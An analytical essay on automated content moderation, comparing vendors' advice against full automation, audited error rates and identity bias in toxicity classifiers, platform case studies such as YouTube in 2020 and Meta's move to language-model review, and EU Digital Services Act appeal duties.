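In Perspective's first years, Jigsaw wrote on its project page, Conversation AI, that it did not recommend automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". It suggested using the scores to help moderators choose what to review, help readers choose what to read, or show authors how their words might come across. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed a standard fact sheet for machine-learning models, used Perspective's toxicity classifier as an example. The sheet excludes fully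 automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals from the classifier's intended uses. Perspective's later documentation, copied in ModsysML's *Google*, lists full automation among the uses to avoid, on the grounds that models will always make some mistakes, so people need a way to catch and correct them.

Microsoft recommends using its service to support human judgment "rather than fully automating a process". It says human reviewers should catch misidentifications and help people who believe the service wrongly flagged their content. Microsoft does not rule out all automatic action, however. In its gaming example, the system rejects a harmless message before a reviewer steps in to help the player.

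OpenAI's advice is less absolute. It tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policies, but its current guide, *Moderation*, suggests starting with the yes-or-no flag for "a first-pass decision" and using the detailed scores for routing and human-review queues. The guide also warns that a chatbot's refusal to help with something harmful can trigger a flag, as the match comment can.

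Google Cloud sells a text-moderation service separate from Perspective. According to *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit of five commercial services, Google tells customers not to depend on the service's scores "for reliability or accuracy" and disclaims responsibility for how customers use them in business decisions. The audit found no statement of intended uses in the documentation for Amazon's Comprehend.

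Vendors also advertise automation. In a 2021 press release, Jigsaw presented as a success the gaming platform FACEIT's use of toxicity scores to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator. Toxic messages fell by 20%. Jigsaw also reported there that the Portuguese media company Cofina had reduced its need for human moderation by 60%. Banning a player is harsher than deleting a comment, and it seems hard to distinguish from the judgments about individuals that the fact sheet excludes. Without a count of wrongly banned players, the 20% drop is little help in judging whether the arrangement was fair.

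Other vendors sell moderation tools and let the customer decide whether to automate fully. Protecto suggests a score at which to block a text outright. Moderation API's *Perspective API alternative* advertises both a rules engine and a review queue, so a customer can build a system with or without human review.

### Unavoidable errors and the need for recourse

Every moderation system makes mistakes, including one staffed entirely by people, so a model should be judged by how many it makes and what they cost. On the example platform, having people read all 6,000 top-scoring posts would cost 6,000 a day, while restoring all 120 permitted posts among them would be worth only 2,400.

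Perspective's documentation asks for less than human review of every decision. Random audits can catch mistakes after the classifier has acted, and appeals can correct some of them. Microsoft's concern for wrongly flagged people also calls for a person they can contact, but that person need not read a post before the classifier removes it. FACEIT's arrangement would meet this need if players knew they could appeal and got a prompt answer. But few wrongly flagged authors appeal, so appeals alone would leave most mistakes uncorrected.

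Jigsaw makes a better argument on its early page, warning that the model will miss kinds of toxicity it has not seen and will wrongly flag comments that resemble earlier toxic ones. These false flags are not evenly distributed, and the overall figure of 2% can hide a much higher rate for people who report abuse or belong to a minority.

### Text without its context

Developers could send Perspective the article or parent comment along with a text, but according to the documentation that ModsysML copied, this doesn't affect the score. The model also doesn't use the author's history, to protect privacy. Hartmann and colleagues report that it processes only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from the published documentation. A long comment that turns abusive in its third paragraph could therefore pass as harmless.

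This problem most affects comments that condemn hate speech by quoting or referring to it. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes a test by researchers at Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and two other universities. Perspective classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of such comments correctly. It did better on hate speech containing a slur, but still detected only 66% of it.

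This reason has weakened more than any of the vendors' others. The test set was HateCheck, on which GPT-6 Sol has since scored 0.976 overall. A language model can also read the surrounding thread if the platform supplies it, though some services limit how much text they accept. Microsoft, for example, accepts at most 1,000 characters per request.

More context also means more personal data. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to take into account who is speaking, who is being targeted and what was said before. They acknowledge that this would expand the records kept on the people least able to bear the risk of exposure. A platform can avoid part of the problem by sending the thread without usernames, but this makes it harder for a model to distinguish a reclaimed slur from an insult.

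### Accuracy figures that do not carry over

Microsoft declines to give a general accuracy figure for its service because performance depends on the customer's use and data. *Lost in Moderation* provides good evidence for this caution. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They used four collections of English texts, in each of which roughly half the texts were hateful:

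- Civil Comments consists of fairly long comments written by people. Jigsaw published it.
- HateXplain contains short posts, many of them with explicit abuse.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and implied hate.
- ToxiGen consists of machine-written texts, whose hatred is mostly implied.

Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless texts that the service wrongly flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts that it missed.

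| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google Cloud | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

(OpenAI's 33% for ToxiGen looks like a slip. The reported accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54%.)

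The auditors measured an AUROC of 0.97 for Perspective on Civil Comments, consistent with the 0.97 to 0.99 in Jigsaw's own fact sheets, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three collections. A customer who had tested Perspective only on Civil Comments would therefore have thought it excellent. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, probably because few of them contain the words it relies on.

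Even the best results would not justify deleting every flagged post. On the example platform, 2% of posts break the rules. If Perspective had the same error rates there as on Civil Comments, deleting every post it flagged would remove 15,820 violations and 32,340 permitted posts a day, or about two permitted posts for each violation. With Amazon's error rates, the ratio would be about four to one.

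However, these figures overstate the risk of a well-run automatic system. The researchers suspect that the thresholds caused some of the errors, because the services ranked texts better than they classified them. A platform that deleted only texts with very high scores would wrongly remove far fewer, and live traffic is easier to classify than benchmarks. This objection to automation does not apply to a customer whose own test goes well.

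The products have changed too. The auditors used an older Microsoft product, Content Moderator. OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024, shortly after the tests ended, and claims in *Omni moderation information for developers* that the new model is more accurate across forty languages.

### Bias against groups and dialects

Vendors have known for years that their models score comments differently when they name certain groups. Jigsaw admitted in Perspective's documentation that comments containing words such as "black", "muslim" or "gay" sometimes get higher scores, because abusive comments in the training data often mention these groups. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3%. The example platform, whose review band can start at 0.30,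 would send the first comment to a reviewer and publish the second. Both scores are far too low for automatic deletion, but in an angrier comment the same bias could push the score over the threshold.

*Lost in Moderation* tested this by swapping one identity word for another in otherwise identical sentences, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great", using 34 pairs of words in about 35,000 sentence pairs. Words for LGBTQ people raised the scores most consistently, in every sample and for every service. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than those with its counterpart. That is enough to move a harmless comment from 0.60 to 0.84, past the point where a platform without reviewers might delete it. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. Amazon's showed the strongest bias, against Muslim and Jewish people, although it disappeared in hateful sentences.

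Words for Latino people often lowered the score compared with "white". The researchers think that training data contain too few attacks on them, which would also explain why the services tended to miss hatred of Latino and Asian people. Most of the services often missed hatred of disabled people too.

The worst results came from Google Cloud on ToxiGen. Among 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, it flagged 385. Its false alarm rate reached 99% for some groups, and its scores separated hateful from harmless texts no better than chance. Microsoft's older service also did no better than chance on ToxiGen's texts about LGBTQ people, with an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.86 for OpenAI's. The samples for each group were small and ToxiGen is partly synthetic, so these rates point to particular weaknesses but cannot predict how often a real user from one of these groups would have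 a post removed.

The researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. Among the wrongly flagged texts, 6% to 9% were counterspeech and up to 10% used reclaimed slurs, depending on the service. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 15% to 27% of the wrong flags from four services but only 6% of Perspective's. Jigsaw's efforts to reduce this bias may have lowered Perspective's share. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* had already found that the fifth version of Jigsaw's toxicity model did much better than the first on sentences built from templates.

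Some of the supposed errors may have been correct decisions. The researchers disagreed with the dataset's label for up to 13% of the flags counted as wrong that they read, and were unsure about a similar share.

There is less evidence on dialects. Texts in dialects such as African-American English accounted for 1% to 7% of the wrong flags, but the audit did not count how many such texts there were, so we don't know how often they get flagged. Hartmann and colleagues cite separate studies in which Perspective flagged African-American English disproportionately. They also report large gaps between languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

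Open models share some of these problems. The Hugging Face page for *unbiased toxic roberta*, a freely available classifier from the vendor Unitary, suggests using the model to help moderators find harmful content faster. The page also warns that the model may be biased against vulnerable minorities, partly because it can misread humorous or self-deprecating language.

Bias is a stronger argument against full automation than the fact that classifiers make errors, but adding a human reviewer does not necessarily remove bias. *Lost in Moderation* cites research showing that moderators also hold stereotypes, and that models can learn these from the moderators' labels. A reviewer who does not know the dialect a post is written in may confirm the classifier's mistake, so these posts need to go to reviewers who know the dialect.

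### Objections to the advice

The advice is convenient for vendors because it costs them nothing and lets them point to their documentation if a customer automates anyway and a wrong removal causes a scandal. A customer who followed it on the example platform, with a person confirming every removal from a score of 0.80 upwards, would need 32 reviewers. *Lost in Moderation* asks whether vendors of paid services should be liable when they give customers no guidance and their products systematically misclassify texts. One reply in *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes the scores as helping developers enforce their own policies, which likewise leaves the decision with the developer.

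Vendors' warnings against full automation can be correct even if they serve the vendors' own interests. But a vendor that makes its customers responsible for moderation decisions should also give them the information they need, such as error rates by group and language, advice on thresholds, and notice of every change to the model. Jigsaw did better than its competitors on error rates and threshold advice, but it did badly on notice, because it retrained Perspective without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

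Much of the advice is also old. When Jigsaw wrote that its models made too many errors, its toxicity model was an early test version that worked only in English. The 2018 fact sheet describes a convolutional neural network, a type of model much weaker at following a conversation than today's language models. Those warnings are weak evidence about a system that reads a policy and a whole thread.

Newer products still come with similar advice. OpenAI suggests human-review queues for its moderation model, which derives from GPT-4o according to Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI moderation guardrail*. Current models' weaker results on real comments also support some caution. Language models have added a new source of error, because the customer now writes the definition of a violation in a prompt, and a careless edit can alter thousands of decisions over a weekend. Hartmann and colleagues point out that people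 track changes to these prompts no more carefully than vendors tracked changes to models.

Another objection is that people make mistakes too. The strength of this objection depends on the score. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time improve the example platform's decisions at scores between 0.80 and 0.99 but would make them worse above 0.99. A rule that a person must confirm every removal does not account for this difference. *Lost in Moderation* adds that Google Cloud may have deliberately accepted its many false alarms, expecting moderators to sort them out. That plan fails if moderators trust the flags too much.

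Many small sites could staff a review queue, because their queues are small. A forum with 2,000 posts a day and the example's mix of scores would get 12 posts a day at 0.99 or above and 20 between 0.80 and 0.99. One volunteer could read all 32 in about half an hour. The forum is more likely to lack a reviewer overnight, but it can hold the doubtful posts until morning or have a language model check them in the meantime.

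Such a forum would find it harder to prove that automatic deletion is safe than to do without it. On the example platform, one reviewer can audit 400 automatic deletions in less than a working day. But the forum would need 33 days to accumulate that many, and by then its users might have switched to a new kind of abuse.

### What Perspective's users must recalibrate

Perspective's closure forces many sites to reconsider how much they automate. The service ends on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas in February. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved, that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and that its own mission has moved to other challenges. This is plausible, but Jigsaw's notice gives no usage figures to support it. In 2021, the service handled 500 million requests a day.

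Some forum operators are replacing Google's Perspective API with language models whose classifications trigger moderation actions automatically. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread for Discourse forum operators, a user asks whether to switch to a general language model and is told to "use AI + Automation". Another participant, who found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate for their community, is told to try the current version. Neither reply mentions first testing the new model's decisions on the forum's own posts.

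A site that moves to another service has to start by comparing the categories. Perspective scores toxicity, severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit language. OpenAI's thirteen categories include harassment, hate and violence, but none specifically for profanity. A children's forum that used Perspective to hide swearing would need a word list or a language model with a written policy.

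The scores also change meaning when a site replaces Perspective, which predicts readers' reactions, with a model such as OpenAI's, which estimates the probability of a policy violation. The site may have raised its threshold for German to offset Perspective's high German scores. If it keeps that threshold with a model that lacks this bias, it will miss violations.

Sites need a separate rule for long texts. OpenAI recommends splitting them into pieces of under 2,000 characters, but *Lost in Moderation* found no advice on what to do when its moderation system flags one piece and clears the others. If a site deletes the whole text because of one flagged piece, longer posts are more likely to be deleted by mistake. If each piece has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a harmless text in five pieces has a 4.9% chance of deletion.

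The safest way to switch is to run both services on the same labelled posts while Perspective still works, and to store its scores, since nobody will be able to reproduce them afterwards. The sample should include plenty of quoted and reclaimed slurs. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored old texts with a later version of Perspective, and the largest jumps from non-toxic to toxic seemed to be in texts containing slurs. A change of vendor could easily cause similar jumps.

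If a platform sets the new threshold to keep the number of deletions the same, it can miss a rise in wrong removals. Suppose the example platform did this and the new model also deleted 6,000 posts a day, but only 94% of them broke the rules. Wrong removals would triple from 120 to 360, and automatic deletion would no longer meet the 95% required by the cost rule.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, which will let researchers compare new tools with Perspective. OpenAI offers dated versions of its model, so a platform can keep the one it has tested. Moderation API promises migration in under an hour, and replacing the code may well be that quick, but labelling 400 of the posts that the new model would delete takes a reviewer most of a working day.

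## What happened when platforms removed posts automatically

ClueBot NG, a volunteer-run program, has been undoing vandalism on the English Wikipedia without human approval since 2010. It scores each new edit with a neural network trained on edits that volunteers labelled. If the score passes a threshold, the bot restores the previous version of the article, usually within seconds, and leaves a warning for the person who made the edit.

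The operators choose the largest acceptable false-positive rate, which is the share of good edits that the bot undoes. They then find the cutoff score that produces this rate on labelled edits held back from training. The bot's Wikipedia page lists a limit of 0.1%, at which the bot catches about 40% of vandalism. At an earlier limit of 0.25%, it caught about 55%. The operators made these measurements themselves, mostly on edits that are now many years old.

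Suppose 5% of edits are vandalism. Out of 100,000 edits, the bot would undo 2,000 vandal edits and 95 good ones, a precision of about 95%. Under the old limit, it would undo 2,750 vandal edits and 238 good ones, a precision of 92%. The operators tightened the limit and gave up 750 correct reverts to spare 143 good edits, as if a wrong revert were at least five times as bad as a missed act of vandalism.

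That is a reasonable choice on Wikipedia, where volunteers watch the list of recent changes and any reader can repair an article. Wrong reverts are also easy to repair, because the deleted text stays in the article's history and anyone can restore it with a click or two. The bot normally won't revert the same person on the same article twice within a day, so it leaves the restored edit in place. People can also report mistakes through a form. On the example platform, authors cannot restore a removed post, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 980 wrong removals a day, about eight times as many as the classifier makes by deleting posts that score 0.99 or more.

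### Twitter and the word "Memphis"

In March 2021, Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours for posting the word "Memphis", which was a harsher action than a revert. Memphis is the name of a city and of a well-known Dutch footballer. According to press reports at the time, Twitter told these users that they had published private information. Twitter blamed a bug, and said the same day that it had fixed it and restored the accounts. It did not publish the number of people affected.

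The TSPA says the exact automation behind the error is unknown, but lists the case as suspected over-blocking due to a manual error. If so, no classifier threshold would have prevented it. A rule that matches one word can seem narrow to its writer but still catch thousands of harmless posts.

Once Twitter knew which word had triggered the suspensions, it could find and reverse them all without waiting for each person to appeal. If a classifier wrongly suspended people for quoting abuse, the mistakes would be harder to find because the quotations would all use different words. The platform would have to recheck past decisions one at a time or rescore them with a repaired model.

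### YouTube with fewer reviewers

YouTube is a larger test, though it involved video, which is usually harder to classify than text. YouTube had already had trouble with context in 2019, when a new policy against Nazi content led it to remove historical and educational videos, another case the TSPA lists.

In March 2020, the pandemic sent many of YouTube's reviewers home, and the company let its software remove more videos before a person had reviewed them. It expected more mistakes, so it generally did not issue strikes, the warnings that can lead to a channel losing its account, unless a person had reviewed the video. YouTube did not publish a threshold or an error target, but it said it had accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where removals more than tripled.

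YouTube's own figures show what happened between the first and second quarters of 2020:

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Appeals are normally a poor measure of how many removals are wrong, but they are somewhat more informative here because people appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters while the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. If the same sorts of people appealed each time, removals had become considerably less accurate. The figures still don't give an error rate. If all removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, more than five million videos would have been removed by mistake in the second quarter, but people with a good case are probably more likely to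 appeal.

The figures also don't show how many harmful videos YouTube would have missed if it had kept the old thresholds with fewer reviewers. The company said it had to choose between removing too much and too little. It put extra staff on appeals and by September 2020 was returning more decisions to human reviewers, the *Financial Times* reported.

### Meta asks for more confidence

Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a video that the company's filters made too many mistakes. Meta would now aim them at illegal content and serious violations, and would usually wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. It would also require much higher confidence before taking content down. Zuckerberg called the changes a trade-off and said, "we're going to catch less bad stuff". He did not give the old or new confidence thresholds.

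Meta's removals fell afterwards. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts on Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. It acted on 5.1 million pieces of content for bullying and harassment, down from 7.9 million, and 366 million for spam, down from 436 million.

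These figures cover images and video as well as text. The thresholds were not the only cause, because Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct at the same time, so some posts it would have removed in 2024 were no longer violations.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), by August 2025 the company had also cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, up from 50% in the previous report. The 50% cut is weak evidence of better accuracy, because a platform that removes half as many posts with the same share of errors also makes half as many wrong removals. The 75% cut is stronger evidence. If a platform goes from 1,000 removals with 200 mistakes to 500 removals with 50 mistakes, its mistakes fall by 75% and its precision rises from 80% to 90%. Meta's removals may well have followed a similar pattern, but the removal counts above are not limited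 to the United States, so they can't confirm it.

Zuckerberg's prediction about catching less is harder to check. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that the prevalence of violations had stayed about the same in most areas. It rose for bullying and harassment on Facebook, which the company attributed largely to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers labelled its samples. Prevalence also counts only violations of the current rules. If a platform permits an insult that it used to forbid, people can see the insult more often while measured prevalence falls.

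### One wrong removal in ten

In December 2025, Meta published its precision, the share of its removals that were correct, for the first time. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram (Meta, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025), so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported these mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people had posted. That figure is much lower because Meta removed less than 1% of content. But with hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, wrongly removing even 0.01% of them would mean at least 20 million mistakes.

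The newest figures are better. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that, at the end of the first half of 2026, an average of around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. The share of wrong removals fell from just under 13% to about 8% on Instagram but hardly changed on Facebook.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that its precision measure covers decisions by both automated systems and reviewers, so it is unfair to Meta's software to compare the 91% figure with the 95% that the example platform requires for automatic deletion. Meta estimates precision from samples, which is much better than relying on appeals, but it does not give separate figures for automatic decisions or for text. Its most confident automatic removals could be 99% correct, with decisions on harder posts lowering the average, or they could be less accurate than the average.

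Quarterly averages also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention a bug in the last quarter of 2025 that raised the number of false positives by over 100% for "a very brief period". Meta did not say what the bug was, how many people it affected or whether the company restored their posts. Meta said the underlying error rate stayed the same, and a bug that doubled mistakes for one day would indeed add only about 1% to a quarter's total.

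Meta credits language models with a further improvement on Facebook, where adult nudity and sexual activity fell from about 0.10% of views in late 2025 to between 0.07% and 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The company says the models closed gaps in enforcement. But in March 2026, Meta had announced that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well, and that its next reports would reflect this. Part of the drop could therefore come from the new measurement method, unless Meta checked it against the old one on the same posts.

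### Language models in place of reviewers

These models were part of a larger plan that Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 to use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Those vendors include Accenture, whose staff had reviewed posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said the new systems worked in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

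In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to test each model against its most experienced reviewers and to put AI first only where the model had consistently outperformed existing systems in all its tests. It also promised to keep measuring accuracy after launch. People would still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against losing an account. Meta did not promise that people would make the final decision on appeals about individual posts, which are far more common in most moderation systems.

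Early results were strongest for fraud and sexual solicitation. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught before. Another found twice as much sexual solicitation as Meta's reviewers, with an error rate more than 60% lower. If that rate is the share of removals that were wrong, and it fell from 10% to 4%, then for every 90 violations and 10 permitted posts that reviewers removed, the model would have removed 180 violations and seven or eight permitted posts. But scams can often be recognized by a copied logo or an odd web address, so these results are little evidence that a model can tell a slur from a report of one.

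The Oversight Board reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions. Four of its co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plan could bring significant benefits, including fewer wrong removals, if it lived up to its goals. They also warned that it was "not without risk".

Meta described the change as "experimenting" in March, but language models had already replaced people for roughly half of all review requests in 2025, according to a June 2026 *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. According to the same report, Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, which would save it billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and pointed to the quality of the decisions.

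One employee told the newspaper that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that such a fast rollout needed more oversight. It would be useful to know which half of the requests the models took over, because the risk is small for duplicate spam reports but much larger for appeals or complaints about hate speech.

Meta also had wider plans to replace staff. In August 2026, Reuters published an investigation by Katie Paul based on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. According to The Next Web's account of it, *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, the company spent the first half of the year planning to have AI agents do much of its employees' daily work. It explored cutting many teams by up to 60%, then dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not work as well as hoped. The plan makes Meta's denial that cost drove the change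 somewhat harder to accept, but it covered far more than moderation, so it doesn't show how well Meta's models judge posts.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta's main evidence for replacing reviewers is its claim that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. Meta gives no baseline for either figure, and "mistakes" could mean only wrong removals or both wrong removals and missed violations.

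The difference is large. On the example platform, 10,000 posts score from 0.80 to 0.99. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time catch 6,300 of the 7,000 violations among them, so a model that finds 10% more catches 6,930 and misses 70. The table shows the two readings, with the usual weights of 20 for a wrong removal and 10 for a missed violation.

| Who decides | Wrong removals | Missed violations | Cost of errors |
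|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 300 | 700 | 13,000 |
| Model with 13% fewer wrong removals | 261 | 70 | 5,920 |
| Model with 13% fewer errors in total | 800 | 70 | 16,700 |

On the second reading, the model makes fewer mistakes and catches more violations, but more than two and a half times as many people have a permitted post removed. Meta's wording fits the first reading better. The company could show which reading is correct by publishing both error rates.

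Replacing reviewers saves the platform money overall, even with the model that wrongly removes 800 posts. The reviewers' time costs 10,000, which brings their total cost to 23,000, while the model's calls cost about 100. A company can have a sound financial case for replacing reviewers even when people who write permitted posts are worse off. Whether it should do so depends on the price that the company, not those users, puts on a wrong removal.

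It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder. Meta quoted 13% and 10% then, and gave the same figures in November as the result of its "latest tests". The new model may have performed exactly like the old one, or Meta may have repeated an earlier result, in which case it needs to test the new model.

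The Decoder also reports that the models learn from reviewers' past decisions. The models can still outperform an average reviewer, because training on many decisions averages out individual reviewers' mistakes, though not the habits that most reviewers share. Comparing the model with the most experienced reviewers can reveal the habits only if those reviewers don't share them.

### What Meta's staff describe

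Several Meta employees gave a less favourable account, anonymously, in the *Guardian* on 25 November 2026. They said that automated systems often removed posts that should have stayed up and misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that each error affected more users because software acts much faster than people.

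They also described teams with too few people left to help. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that some teams had two-thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae reports that teams shrank to a half or a third. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision, even for people who knew someone at the company.

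Meta denied enforcing its rules according to people's politics or activism. It repeated its test results and said that people could appeal. Infobae points out that the results come from internal tests, that Meta did not describe the method or the languages covered, and that no one has independently checked them.

Both sides could be right. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 10% of posts in every language, and the smaller languages together make up 5% of decisions. A model that is wrong on 8.1% of posts in the large languages and 20% in the smaller ones would make 13% fewer mistakes overall, but people who write in the smaller languages would see twice as many as before. A few employees cannot establish how common such failures are, but they would notice them before the failures showed up in an average.

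Counts by outside groups are suggestive at best. The campaign group Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026, of which 514 were on Meta's platforms. It had recorded 210 on those platforms in all of 2025. Infobae cautions that the group's records do not show that every decision was wrong or that AI caused every suspension. The count may also have risen because more people heard of the group and reported to it. The appeal records are still worrying, because only 98 of the 296 cases in which people said they had appealed had a documented response, and it is not known whether a person wrote it.

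Facebook's systems for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, according to internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked and *Politico* reported on in October 2021. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, begins with this statistic.

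The figure probably means that 77% of the Arabic content the systems deleted, or of some sample of it, was nonviolent. Read literally, it would mean that they deleted most ordinary Arabic posts, which cannot be right. On the more likely reading, precision would have been only 23%, far too low for removal without review. The statistic describes older classifiers, not how today's language models handle Arabic. But a worldwide average could easily have hidden the problem, and the public learned of it only through a leak.

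### Why the platforms' figures cannot be compared

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large platforms also report how many automated decisions they make and how often these are wrong. A higher automated share or a lower error rate may reflect only what a platform counts, so these numbers are not a reliable way to rank platforms.

Suppose people on the example platform review all posts scoring from 0.30 to 0.99 and make no mistakes. The classifier deletes 6,000 posts a day, 2% of them wrongly, and people delete 12,000, so a third of removals are automated. One day a spammer sends 50,000 copies of a known scam, and the platform deletes them all by exact match. The automated share of removals rises to 82%, and the automated error rate falls to 0.2%. The classifier still wrongly deletes 120 posts that day, and people who quote slurs are just as likely as before to have their posts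 deleted.

Platforms can also count different things as automated. YouTube reported that software was the first to detect about 95% of the videos it removed in the second quarter of 2020. In ordinary times, a person often decides whether to remove a video after software detects it, so this figure doesn't measure how many videos were removed without review. If first detection counted as automation, all removals on the example platform would be automated, because the classifier finds even the posts in the band that people then remove.

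Error rates have the same problem. Meta's two figures for late 2025 count the same mistakes, one as a share of removals (one in ten) and the other as a share of posts (less than one in a thousand). Another platform might report the share of removals that it reversed on appeal, which will be low if appealing is difficult. Each company also judges errors against its own rules, so one that forbids all slurs would count the deletion of the match comment as correct, while one that allows them to be quoted would count it as a mistake.

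If a platform's rules and methods stay the same, its figures are more useful for tracking it over time than for comparing it with other platforms. To compare platforms, outside researchers would need to take random samples of removed posts from each, in the same languages and categories, and judge them without knowing what the platform had decided. They would also have to report how often each platform had broken its own rules and how strict those rules were.

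### What the better outcomes had in common

A platform can tolerate more mistakes if it can undo them easily. The cost rule's 95% limit for automatic deletion assumes that a wrong removal is as bad as 20 reviews. If users could restore their own posts in a few seconds, as on Wikipedia, a wrong removal might be only as bad as 5 reviews, which would lower the limit to 80%. If wrongly suspending an account is as bad as 100 reviews, the limit for suspensions is 99%. Twitter's bug was so damaging because it suspended people at once for using an ordinary word. YouTube made its mistakes less harmful in 2020 by withholding strikes, so a wrongly removed video usually didn't endanger the whole channel.

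Narrow rules help when they match few innocent posts, however the rules are worded. ClueBot NG leaves more than half of vandalism to people and does not handle disputes about bias or sources. Meta's best early results came from scams and impersonation, where there is often evidence besides the text. The poor record on Arabic came from a category where news, condemnation and support can contain the same words.

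A measured error rate is useful only if it describes the decisions that the platform automated. ClueBot NG's operators first set a limit on wrong reverts, then accepted whatever recall that limit allowed. YouTube learned from appeals that its accuracy had probably fallen, but only after millions of removals. Meta now measures precision from samples, an improvement on 2020. It could also publish separate figures for automatic removals in each major language without revealing its thresholds.

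Automation also tends to increase appeals just as a company is cutting the staff who could answer them. YouTube's appeals doubled within a quarter, and it reinstated 160,000 videos because it had people to review them again. Meta's employees describe a lack of such reviewers. Handling appeals takes fewer staff than full review. On the example platform, 130 appeals a day would take three people at ten minutes each, while reading all 6,000 automatic deletions would take 12.

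## Appeals and the legal duty to involve people

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires most platforms to answer appeals. Platforms may delete posts automatically, but authors have a right to complain, and the law limits how far software may decide those complaints.

Suppose the example platform operates in the EU and its classifier deletes the match comment with a score of 0.995. (A newspaper's own comments section can fall outside the DSA's rules for online platforms if it is only an accessory to the news. A social network cannot use that exception.)

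### From deletion to complaint

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, does not require a person to read a comment before a platform deletes it. Recital 54, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions decisions made "exclusively by automated means". Article 14 only requires platforms to describe their algorithms and human review in their terms, and to enforce their rules with due regard for freedom of expression. Platforms now make half of all moderation decisions without human control, according to heise online's *50 million times right*.

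Article 17 requires the platform to send the author a statement of reasons by the time the deletion takes effect. The platform must give the rule it applied, the facts it relied on and the ways to contest the decision. It must also disclose whether software found the comment and what part software played in the decision. Article 17 does not require the classifier's score. It would still be useful to quote the slur as the reason for the deletion, because the author could then reply that he was reporting someone else's words.

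The same duty covers suspensions, lost advertising income and demotion, so a platform that demotes a post has to tell its author. The Act makes an exception for deceptive commercial spam and for users whose contact details the platform does not have.

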